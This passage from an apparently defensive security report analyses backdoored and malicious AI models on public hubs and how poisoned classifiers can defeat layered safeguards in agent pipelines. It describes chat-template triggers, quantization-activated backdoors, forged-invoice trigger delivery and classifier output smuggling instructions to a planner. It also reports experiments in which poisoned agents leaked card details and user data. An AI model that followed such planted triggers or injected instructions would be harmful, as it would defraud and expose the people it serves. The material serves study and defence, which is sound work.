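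Zhao and colleagues also built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It examined 705,991 models and identified 91 as malicious, about 1 in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used a feature of the Keras library that can hold custom code. Some gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded them. Manual review showed that some of the flagged code was researchers' proofs of concept that did no direct harm.

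MalHug showed that people upload malicious files to a public model hub. At the time, more than half of the models there used pickle-based formats. But MalHug searched for suspicious code and didn't test how models label documents, so its count can't be used to estimate how many classifiers have learned triggers.

Malicious loading code kept appearing after 2024. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. Their makers had deliberately broken the pickle files after the malicious code. Python ran that code before reaching the break, while Hugging Face's scanner reported an error and missed it. In March 2026, halaali198's *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reported a fake language model with 108 downloads in three days. No scanner on the hub had flagged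 it, although its file was only 10 kilobytes, far too small to hold such a model's weights.

### Choosing by name and popularity

A developer who needs a classifier often searches a model hub and chooses a model with a well-known name and many downloads. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that, according to The Hacker News (2026), finds and redacts personal data in text. A company might install it as a safeguard to redact documents before passing them to other software.

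HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a counterfeit repository that the security company found on May 7. The fake copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script first ran decoy code that imitated loading a model. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and that command led to a program that stole passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attack worked only on Windows and failed silently on Linux and macOS.

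The counterfeit reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that matched one of two auto-generated patterns. The number of real victims is unknown.

The attackers evidently expected people to install a safeguard model from an unfamiliar account. That supports the second premise, but unlike in the supplier example, ordinary malware did the damage as soon as someone ran the script, and HiddenLayer reports no learned trigger or false label.

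Popularity is easy to fake on a larger scale too. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports a campaign in late November 2026 in which the attackers' accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing program code. The campaign targeted gamers, but developers comparing classifiers rely on similar counts. Attackers can also exploit a real reputation. Zhao and colleagues describe attackers who use leaked credentials to enter respected accounts, or who register names that respected organisations have abandoned.

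### Copies and later versions

Many users run a copy of a model prepared by someone other than its publisher. Large developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers then quantize them, which means rounding each weight so the model fits on a smaller computer. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. Anyone who makes such a copy can also change the other parts of the package.

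Rounding a model's weights can also activate a backdoor. *Mind the Gap* presents an attack in which a language model seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves after someone converts it to a rounded GGUF version. Across three models and nine kinds of rounding, the gap between the two versions reached 88.7 percent for writing insecure code and 85.0 percent for inserting content chosen by the attacker. Testing the original therefore doesn't show that the rounded copy is safe, even if the person who made the copy was honest. A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning, so fine-tuned versions carry a risk too.

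Automatic updates can bring in a change after the company finishes testing. Software that requests a model by name alone normally receives the publisher's latest upload. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign that used such an update. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total.

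An account called Mir2k published two of the five on November 14 and 16, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行*. Both files already had a Windows remote-control program attached after the weights, where software that runs models doesn't read, but nothing in them started it. Until November 26, a check of the chat template would have found nothing wrong. That day the account changed the template so that the model opened every reply with a command to unpack and run the program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) points out that people who had downloaded the files earlier had the program but not the changed template.

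The "victims" in the headline are downloads, not infections. A Russian account of the case, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, explains that chatting with a Mir2k model did not infect a computer unless the user ran the command it printed. A publisher could use the same two-step method to deliver a learned backdoor, by offering a clean classifier for a year and then uploading poisoned weights under the same name. This is an inference from the Mir2k case, in which the update changed a template.

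Someone who broke into the hub could alter models that companies already trust. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into Hugging Face and reached internal datasets and credentials. SC Media reports that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets, though this is the company's own finding.

### When an agent chooses the model

An agent could also pick a model while it works. If it has command-line access, it can run the same download command as a developer. There is little public evidence that agents do this, so the route is mostly an inference from what agents have permission to do.

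The closest measurement is of attacks through tools. Fogel and colleagues used Agent Security Bench, a set of test tasks in which each agent has legitimate tools and one supplied by an attacker. Even with no trigger present, the attack succeeded in 17.2 percent of runs against agents running on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, probably because the attacker's tools had plausible descriptions. An agent that relies on a tool's description may also rely on a classifier's description. But choosing from a short list of tools is much simpler than searching a hub with three million models.

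### Triggers in a chat template

The same study, first published in February 2026, tested whether someone who redistributes a model can add a trigger without touching the weights. Let m be a conversation and T(m) the prompt that the original template makes from it. The attacker chooses a trigger τ and a hidden instruction π, and replaces T with a new template T′:

- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ
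- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

This has the same form as the definition of a backdoored classifier, but here the second line holds exactly. Without the trigger, the model receives the same prompt, character for character, so no test on ordinary inputs can reveal a difference. When the trigger is present, the instruction appears in the position reserved for the system's operator, and chat models learn to obey instructions placed there.

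Fogel and colleagues tested this on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran the clean and altered templates with and without the trigger, using 500 inputs for each of the four conditions. One hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6 percent to 14.8 percent when the altered template was used with the trigger. In the two other conditions, it changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Another instruction was to insert a web address chosen by the attacker. The average success rate was 90 percent when the address was visible, 81 percent when it was hidden in the page code and 67 percent when it was encoded.

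The agent tests gave more varied results. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, agents did what the attacker wanted in 60.9 percent of triggered cases with Mistral-8B, 68.9 percent with GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2 percent with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8 percent. Qwen3-8B's reasoning often covered only the user's task or ran out of space before it finished, so its lower rate does not mean that it detected the attack.

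In a separate demonstration, a browsing agent bought two items from a mock shop. Its altered template was triggered by words that normally appear on a payment form, and in all four triggered trials the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase. Four trials are too few to show that the attack works reliably, since an attack that works half the time would succeed in all four about 6 percent of the time.

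The researchers also uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners raised no warning. They look for malware and unsafe code, but a template of this kind is plain text that uses only standard commands. Checking the model's page may not help either, because an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*.

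By November, people outside research labs were using the method against agents. The other three malicious models that Düzgün found were on a public hub, under an account called timdedid, and had 482 downloads in total. ThreatRoundup reports that their templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed a very common phrase. Düzgün could not determine what the script contained, and there is no report that an agent ran it. These models differed from poisoned classifiers in that they were language models and their triggers were not learned.

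Switching to Safetensors would not remove this risk. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article by 黃 on the Hong Kong news site HK01, cites the company Spectrum Security as saying that Safetensors models also rely on a separate template file that an attacker can alter.

### How the trigger reaches the classifier

Once the supplier company runs the poisoned classifier, the attacker can activate the trigger without access to the company's computers. The pipeline accepts documents from outsiders, so the attacker can email an invoice containing the trigger phrase. Agents that read web pages or shared files are exposed in the same way. In the mock shop, the agent encountered its trigger on the payment page during an ordinary purchase. The July intruders got into Hugging Face in a similar way, through a malicious dataset that the company's own software processed.

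Someone who poisons a classifier may not know which companies use it, since a public download count doesn't name them. They can get round this by sending the same forged invoice to many companies. If 1 company in 1,000 used the classifier, sending the invoice to 10,000 companies would reach about ten that use it.

The trigger then has to remain in the text that the intake agent passes to the classifier. A fixed phrase will remain if the agent copies the text word for word, but may disappear if the agent summarises or translates the document. A summary would probably preserve a trigger based on topic, but not one based on writing style. The classifier's input limit can also cut off the trigger. BERT, for example, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so a phrase on the fourth page of a contract may never reach it unless the harness splits the document into parts.

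Suppose the phrase survives in 70 percent of cases, and the classifier then answers "trusted" in 95 percent of those. One forged invoice succeeds with probability 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67 percent. If the forger sends three and their outcomes are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.335³, or about 96 percent. In practice the outcomes are linked, because an intake agent that summarises every invoice might remove the phrase from all three. Failure is also risky for the forger, since an invoice that the classifier labels "suspicious" goes to the security staff.

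The company can make delivery harder by accepting documents only from registered suppliers. The forger would then have to register as one or break into a supplier's mail account. Both are possible, but they take more work than sending an email from a new address.

In some attacks, the attacker doesn't have to deliver the trigger. Fogel and colleagues chose phrases that users would naturally type, so victims set off the attack themselves. Such triggers suit an attacker who wants to steal data from anyone who uses the model. They are less useful for invoice fraud, where the attacker needs one particular document to pass and wants the trigger to be rare in others.

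### What pinning, signatures and provenance prove

Pinning a model means making the software load one exact version every time. The company can identify that version by its hash, a short code computed from every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, changing a single byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

In the November case, for example, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a model on Ollama, another service for distributing models, was still available and had 173 downloads. KIberblick could identify it without downloading it because its hash matched that of a malicious file Düzgün had already analyzed. For a classifier that nobody has examined, a matching hash proves only that the company is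 running the file it chose.

Pinning would still have stopped the Mir2k update. A company that pinned one of those models on November 20 would have kept the old template on November 26, along with the inactive malware. Pinning also keeps test results valid, because the company keeps using the file it tested. But it doesn't control what a program fetches from elsewhere. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its command from a text-sharing site, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing the repository or any of its hashes.

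A digital signature proves that the holder of a certain key approved a file. A provenance record describes how the file was made, such as its source and the steps that produced it. Conventional software has a standard for such records, SLSA, but Fogel and colleagues report that GGUF files circulate without signatures, build records or a documented chain of custody. Checking for OpenAI's signature, or looking carefully at the account name, would have exposed the counterfeit Privacy Filter.

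Neither measure helps if the publisher is the attacker, because a publisher who poisons a classifier can sign it with a genuine key. An honest publisher will also unknowingly sign a poisoned classifier if an outsider has contaminated its training data. If someone later discovers the contamination, a detailed provenance record would show which other models used the same data.

Templates are easier to check than weights because people can read them. Fogel and colleagues propose comparing each downloaded template with the original publisher's and have released a tool for this. But many companies change templates for good reasons, so the comparison raises false alarms. Reading every template may still be manageable, because the 1.8 million GGUF files contained only 3,130 distinct ones. At ten minutes each, one reviewer could read them in about 520 hours.

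No reviewer can find a trigger by reading a model's weights. Comparing them with another model's weights doesn't show whether the model is poisoned, since unpoisoned models differ from each other too. If the supplier company pins a poisoned classifier, the hash will match at every check, and the trigger will still work when the forged invoice arrives.

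## How one false label can switch off several safeguards

When the forged invoice arrives, the poisoned classifier outputs "trusted". A few lines of code in the harness look up that label in a table of rules and apply the matching rules, as they would for an honest invoice. No language model interprets the label, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade one. The more rules refer to the label, the more protection the company loses.

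### Four ways to drop a safeguard

A pipeline drops a safeguard when it lets through an item that the safeguard is meant to stop or send for review. The simplest case is a missed detection, in which the check runs and gives the wrong answer. The harness can also skip a check because a label exempts the item, even if the check works and would have caught it.

A label can also change how the pipeline handles an item, for instance by giving an agent more tools or a higher payment limit. Every check may still run, but a limit that would have contained the damage no longer applies. Finally, a check can fail open, which means it lets the item through when it crashes, times out or returns something the software can't read. A check that fails closed stops the item instead.

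A trigger that makes the classifier output "trusted" directly causes only the missed detection. The company's own rules then cause the system to skip a check or change mode.

### The forged invoice, step by step

Suppose the company also runs a content scanner, a separate program that searches documents for harmful links, hidden text and known signs of forgery. The intake agent extracts the invoice's text, including the trigger phrase, and the classifier returns "trusted" with a score of 0.99. Because the score exceeds 0.90, the harness applies the rules for "trusted" documents. Under those rules, it skips the scanner and the reviewers' queue and sends the invoice to the worker agent that prepares payments.

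One wrong answer has removed three safeguards. The classifier failed to detect the problem, and the harness then skipped the other two. If the rules for "trusted" also raise the limit for payments without a second approval from $5,000 to $50,000, the label has changed the mode too.

The company's monitoring may show nothing unusual. The log lists the scan as "not required", and the scanner's error statistics stay the same because it never received the invoice. Staff who monitor each safeguard separately would see all three working.

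Builders use exemptions like these to save time and money. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in a coding agent, where a classifier replaces the user's approval of risky actions. A fast first stage decides whether to block each action. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about it. Otherwise, the action runs without going through the second stage.

On 10,000 real actions, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But the second stage can only overturn a block, so it also raised the share of missed attempts to leak data from 1.8 to 5.7 percent in a test of 1,000 synthetic attempts. Anthropic uses its own model as the classifier, so this is evidence that products contain such exemptions, but not that anyone has exploited one with a trigger.

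### What the exemption does to the numbers

The supplier classifier mislabels 1 percent of all documents, but its error rate on forged invoices could well be higher. Suppose that the classifier, the scanner and the human reviewer each miss 5 percent of forged invoices. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same one with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125 percent, which is one forged invoice in 8,000.

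Let a be the share of forged invoices that the classifier labels "trusted", and q the share of those invoices that the other two checks also miss. The combined miss rate is then a × q. If the checks are independent, q is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. If the harness skips both checks whenever the label is "trusted", q is 1 and the combined miss rate is a. For forged invoices with the trigger, a is the attack success rate, here 95 percent.

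| Design | Miss rate without the trigger | Miss rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| All three checks run, with independent errors | 0.0125% | 0.24% |
| All three run, but the scanner uses a copy of the classifier | 0.25% | 4.75% |
| "Trusted" skips the scanner and the reviewer | 5% | 95% |

The trigger makes a miss 19 times as likely in every design, while the exemption makes it 400 times as likely. Even without an attacker, the exemption lets through one in 20 ordinary forged invoices.

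The design with the copied classifier suffers from common-mode failure, in which several checks fail together from a single cause. Both checks produce a label, but the copy has the same backdoor and makes the same mistakes, so it adds no protection and the human reviewer is the only real second check.

### Whether layered defence already solves the problem

Security engineers have long placed several checks in sequence so that no single failure is decisive. They could fairly argue that one bad classifier poses little threat to a company with such layers. The table shows this is true when all three checks run independently, since even a triggered invoice then gets through only about once in 420 attempts.

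The protection from layered safeguards depends on what the layers share. If the other layers rely on one classifier's label, a false label can switch them off. Two classifiers trained on the same contaminated data may both respond to the same trigger. The same can happen if their makers started from the same poisoned base model, because a backdoor can survive further training.

Even clean layers often fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate for two checks that receive the same input:

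p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two checks that each miss 5 percent, the joint rate is 0.25 percent if ρ = 0, 2.15 percent if ρ = 0.4, and 5 percent if ρ = 1. Correlation reduces the benefit of a second check, but the benefit disappears only if the second check catches nothing that the first one misses.

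Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such joint failures on 560 agent actions that a gate should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, which missed 13.4 percent of the actions. The others were language models acting as judges. When the patterns were paired with a judge that missed 10.5 percent, 1.3 percent of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their errors were independent. When two judges that each missed 10.5 percent were paired, 5.2 percent got past both, compared with the 1.1 percent expected from independent errors.

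Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. For the two judges, this number is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. The data do not show whether the judges shared a weakness or some actions were hard to recognise. Any link between the patterns and the judges was too weak to detect, but that does not prove they were independent.

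*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between language models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Buying models from different providers may not solve this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

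Independent checks also have to be good at the task. In Yang's tests on cloud systems, which the pattern rules did not cover, the rules missed 52.9 percent of dangerous actions. Improving one layer may not improve the whole system. An extra pack of rules cut the pattern layer's miss rate by a fifth, but it caught none of the dangerous actions that any group of three judges had missed.

A pipeline with many safeguards can still depend mostly on one of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed placed seven safeguards around a small chat model and attacked each with a program built with knowledge of that defence. Without safeguards, 74 percent of attacks succeeded. A guard classifier cut this to 3 percent and another safeguard to 65 percent, while the other five had no measurable effect. If someone had poisoned the classifier, the remaining six would probably have offered little protection against the same attack.

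Neither experiment included a backdoored model. A planted trigger might cause fewer checks to fail together than an ordinary hard case does, because a check developed separately is unlikely to respond to the trigger. For example, code that compares the invoice's bank details with those on file would work the same with or without the trigger.

Human review is also independent in this sense, but people can be poor at it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, the testers caught only 6.

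Anthropic was comparing its own product with the alternative, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. The result may not apply well to an accountant who carefully reviews a few invoices. But the testers' block rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so a reviewer with hundreds of documents a day might miss far more than the 5 percent assumed above.

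### Scores, routes and votes

A harness may use the classifier's score to control several checks. For example, it might skip the scanner above 0.90 and the human reviewer above 0.97. A triggered score of 0.99 makes the invoice skip both, even though the second threshold is stricter. Raising the thresholds to 0.995 would prevent this, but it would also send many legitimate invoices to the reviewers.

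A label that decides only who handles a document, not whether it passes, can still remove a safeguard if the routes have different checks or permissions. In the supplier pipeline, a document labeled "suspicious" goes to the security staff, while one labeled "trusted" goes to an agent that prepares payments. A false "trusted" label therefore keeps the invoice from the people who would have examined it, even if no rule mentions an exemption.

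When the classifier has one vote among several, the effect of a false label depends on how the harness counts the votes. For example, a harness might use three independent classifiers that each call 5 percent of forged invoices "trusted", one of which has a backdoor that works 95 percent of the time.

- If all three must vote "trusted", a triggered invoice passes 0.24 percent of the time.
- If two votes are enough, it passes 9.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent without the trigger.
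- If one vote is enough, it passes about 95 percent of the time.

A majority vote among three models gives considerable protection if one is poisoned, but almost none if two are copies of the same poisoned model, because the copies form the majority. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that a simple majority is not enough when the voters' failures are correlated, as they may be within one model family.

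Adding more voters does not remove the risk of shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1 percent. The estimate rests on just 17 problems, but no voting rule could have answered those problems correctly.

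### Failing open and failing closed

MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in its catalogue of software weaknesses, describes failing open as falling back to a less secure state than necessary after an error. MITRE says designers typically choose this to keep a product working and save on support costs. GCVE's *CWE-636*, a page in a vulnerability database, lists 129 vulnerabilities of this type. One was in OpenClaw, an agent framework whose connection to a chat service could fail open when a piece of information about the channel was missing.

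Software meant to protect a system can fail open by default. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library explains that if a guardrail cannot run, for example because a setting names an invalid model, the library reports that the guardrail was not triggered and the program continues. Later code gets the same result as if the check had run and found nothing wrong. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although MITRE uses "failing safe" for the opposite behavior. Developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead.

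A classifier with four fixed labels nearly always returns one of them, but a small chat model used as a classifier can return any text. An attacker could therefore train it to respond to a trigger with text that the harness can't read. An unusually long document might have the same effect without a backdoor. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guard models on long inputs and classed two as parsing failures, meaning that software could not read their verdicts.

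Failing closed prevents these cases, but it doesn't stop a false "trusted" label, because the pipeline treats that label as a usable answer. It also delays work during outages. If the supplier classifier is down for one hour of an eight-hour day, 1,250 documents wait, and checking them by hand at two minutes each takes about 42 hours.

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had a much larger failure on November 18, 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). A database change doubled the size of a file that its system for detecting automated visitors used. According to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, the file exceeded a fixed limit, and the newer servers returned errors instead of web pages. The older servers kept running but produced scores of zero, so customers who had set rules using those scores blocked real visitors. No attacker was involved. According to Engadget's *Cloudflare outage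 was not caused by a cyber attack*, it was Cloudflare's first outage since 2019 to stop most of its core traffic.

For the supplier company, the choice depends on how much each kind of error costs. Suppose checking a document by hand costs $1 in staff time and a paid forgery costs $20,000. Failing closed is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 20,000 affected documents is a forgery that the manual check would catch. Payments probably meet that test, especially if forgers can cause the fault themselves, but delivery notes probably don't.

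Stopping a document for review helps only if someone reviews it. One of Yang's judges labeled 47 of the 560 dangerous actions "review", so its miss rate was 1.4 percent if a person dealt with those actions and 9.8 percent if nobody did.

### False alarms that lead staff to remove the filter

A trigger can also make the classifier label harmless documents "suspicious". Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, and Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found that attackers can make safety filters flag harmless inputs. Both teams warn that these false alarms could lead people to loosen or disable the filters.

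Suppose the trigger appears in 500 of the company's documents a day, while only 10 documents are genuinely suspicious. About 98 percent of the alarms are false, and checking them takes 17 hours of staff time each day. The security staff might raise the threshold for "suspicious", exempt the kind of document that causes most alarms, or switch the classifier off. A forged invoice could then pass without any trigger, because the staff have weakened or removed the safeguard.

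This attack is slower and easier to notice than one that relies on a false "trusted" label. A trigger that common would have shown up in the company's tests, so the attacker would need one that was rare during testing and became common later. The staff might also respond by replacing the classifier, which would remove the backdoor.

Users loosen safeguards even without an attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands skip the classifier.

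## How a classifier's output can be read as an instruction

The supplier company's planner is a language model, and the harness includes the classifier's output in the planner's prompt. If that output contains sentences as well as a label, the planner may follow them as instructions, even ones the company never planned for. Ordinary code could respond to the label only in the ways its programmer provided for.

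### One text for everything

Before the planner takes a step, the harness combines the company's standing instructions, the current task, the results of earlier tool calls and the classifier's output into one prompt. Tags mark each part's role, such as system (the company that runs the agent), user or tool. The model receives the whole prompt, including the tags, as a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that every token in that sequence can influence what the agent does next.

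Developers train models to rank instructions by their source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) lists the intended order as system, user, earlier conversation and tool output. Only training enforces this order, whereas conventional software separates commands from data by design. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tags and written warnings as useful, but not as a hard security boundary.

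Models don't track the tags reliably either. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped the same web text in five different tags and trained a simple detector to recognise each tag from the model's internal activity. They then put tool tags around real user messages. In four models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, the detector still gave these messages a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text, and at most 20 percent of being tool output. The models' internal activity reflected how the text was written more than how it was tagged.

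This confusion also predicted whether an agent would obey. Ye and colleagues tried 1,000 times to get an agent to leak a file by putting a command in a web page it was summarising, and varied how the page introduced the command. The agent obeyed 2 percent of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70 percent of the time when it registered most strongly.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can't guarantee the boundary at all. Imagine a detector that sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

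½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two kinds of representation are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best detector is wrong 5 percent of the time. A word starts with the same representation whoever wrote it, so TV is below 1 at that stage. The deeper representations, which take context into account and determine the model's actions, are a different matter. For these the paper assumes some overlap and doesn't prove it. The theorem also says nothing about how often attacks succeed, so a model without a guaranteed boundary might still resist nearly all of them.

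The same words can also be data in one prompt and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* gives the example of an agent that reads an email about a project. If the user has asked for a summary, the email is material to report. Under a different request, the same email amounts to an instruction to share the project's details. The supplier company faces this problem because it wants its planner to act on what the classifier reports. If the company's standing instructions require the planner to follow the classifier's findings, those findings gain some of the force of an instruction.

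### How much a label can convey

A signal chosen from K possibilities carries at most log₂ K bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A label from the company's list of four therefore carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Two bits are enough for a poisoned classifier to select any of the four responses the company has prepared, but not to specify a new one.

A classifier can convey much more information when it returns text than when it returns only a label. A 50-token explanation of its decision, with each token drawn from a vocabulary of 30,000, can carry up to 50 × log₂ 30,000, or about 744 bits. That is more than enough for an instruction containing a name, an amount and an account number.

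| What the planner receives | Who wrote the words | Most the classifier can convey per document | What a poisoned classifier can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label from the company's own list | The company | 2 bits | Select one of four prepared responses |
| The same label and a score with two decimals | The company | Under 9 bits | Select a response and pass score thresholds |
| A label name copied from the downloaded package | The classifier's publisher | 2 bits, but each name can be a whole sentence | Insert a sentence written before the download |
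| A label and a reason of 50 tokens | The classifier | About 746 bits | Write a new order |

The label names are easy to overlook. The publisher can put a sentence in the downloaded package's list of label names, where the company expects a word. If the harness copies that name into the prompt, the sentence becomes part of the planner's input. The company's tests would reveal odd names for the four ordinary labels, but the package might include a fifth label that appears only with the trigger. The company can rule this out by reading the list, which takes about a minute.

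A classifier could in theory spell out an instruction through the labels it gives to many documents. At 8 bits per character, a 100-character instruction needs 800 bits, or 400 labels at 2 bits each. The planner would have to receive those labels together and decode them, which a clean planner is unlikely to do. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) still recommend limiting the length of any list that one component passes to another, to prevent such encoding.

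The calculation also assumes that the planner is clean. If someone had poisoned the planner as well, a single label could trigger a long sequence of harmful actions, because the instructions would already be in the planner's weights.

### The invoice with a bare label

In the simplest design, the harness adds one line to the planner's prompt, with the invoice's number and the label "trusted". The planner can then send the invoice to the worker that prepares payments, or still ask for a review if something else looks wrong. At worst, the executor pays the forged invoice, up to the harness's limit. An attacker can't use the label to instruct the planner to change another supplier's records or mail out a contract, because the label can't express either action.

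The "trusted" label may, however, make the planner more willing to believe the invoice. Suppose the forger has also written an order into the invoice's small print. A planner might ignore that order in an unknown document but follow it in one that the company's own classifier has labelled "trusted". *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites an experiment on trivia questions that suggests how strong this effect can be. In seven of eight models, a note from a "verified source" that supported a wrong answer overturned 45 to 88 percent of correct answers. In the supplier company's case, the order would still come from the invoice, where an input filter might find it.

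### The invoice with a written reason

Many companies would want a reason with each label, so that their staff can understand the classifier's decisions. Suppose the supplier company uses a small chat model as its classifier and asks it for a label and a one-sentence reason. For an honest invoice, the reason might mention a matching order number. For the forged invoice, the trigger makes the model write a sentence that looks like a company policy notice about this supplier changing banks and needing its stored account details updated. The harness pastes the label and the sentence into the planner's prompt, close to the company's real policies.

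A planner that treats the sentence as policy assigns the change to the worker that updates supplier records. The company can then lose much more than one payment, because the routine check relies on the account on file, which is now the forger's. Later forgeries in that supplier's name would pass the check without any trigger, and the supplier's genuine invoices would fail it.

The planner used only tools and permissions that the company had given it. But nobody there had connected the label "trusted" to changing records, and a review of the rules for each label would not have revealed the risk.

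### Why this differs from an order hidden in a document

In the usual kind of prompt injection, an outsider writes the instruction into a document, email or web page, where a filter on incoming text can look for it. In this attack, the forged invoice needs to contain only the harmless-looking trigger phrase. The instruction first appears in the classifier's output, after the scan, and the company may not have thought to scan the output of its own safeguard.

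Text from an outside document normally enters the prompt as a tool result or as marked-off data. But a builder who regards the classifier as part of the company's own system might paste its output into the system message, next to genuine instructions, where it has more influence.

Laddha and colleagues measured how much the placement of conflicting instructions matters. They wrote 1,080 scenarios with harmless conflicts, such as two different naming styles for the same file, and collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models with 0.6 billion to 122 billion parameters. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, 72 to 95 percent followed the first when both were in the same message, but only 23 to 63 percent did when they were in separate messages. A builder who pastes the classifier's reason above the company's policy in the same message could therefore accidentally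 give the reason priority.

The distinction between user messages and tool results gave only partial protection. When the two conflicted and the model followed one of them, Qwen3-14B with reasoning off followed the user in 53 percent of cases, and Qwen3.5-2B with reasoning on did so in 79 percent. By a keyword count, at most 2.92 percent of replies to two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. A model has little reason to resist a harmless naming style, so these results probably overstate how often it would follow a harmful instruction from a tool.

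### Experiments with poisoned agents

In the closest experiments, researchers poisoned the agent's own language model, which chooses the actions. In an early example, *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) trained three open models, with 6 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, to run commands, browse the web and shop online. Half of the training data contained a trigger and a harmful action, such as downloading malware or buying a particular product. The trigger worked 85 to 100 percent of the time in the main tests, and the harmful action never occurred without it. After further training on clean data, the trigger still worked at least 90 percent of the time.

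In the browsing and shopping tasks, the agent came across the trigger in a web page or product listing during its work, much as the supplier company's pipeline would come across the forged invoice. The large share of poisoned data limits what the experiment shows about outsiders who contaminate someone else's data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the attack used no more than 500 poisoned examples but warns against calling this a tiny contamination. When Wang and colleagues reduced the poisoned share to 20 percent, the attack's success rate on the command tasks was still 100 percent with one training method but fell to 35 percent with another.

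In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) succeeded with a much smaller share of poisoned examples. Their agents learned to send users' personal data to an outside server when a trigger appeared. In τ-Bench, a simulation of customer service, adding 40 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones had no effect. With 80, the attack worked 1 percent of the time, and with 100 it worked 97 percent of the time. The poisoned agents completed their normal tasks about as well as cleanly trained ones, so performance tests did not reveal the attack.

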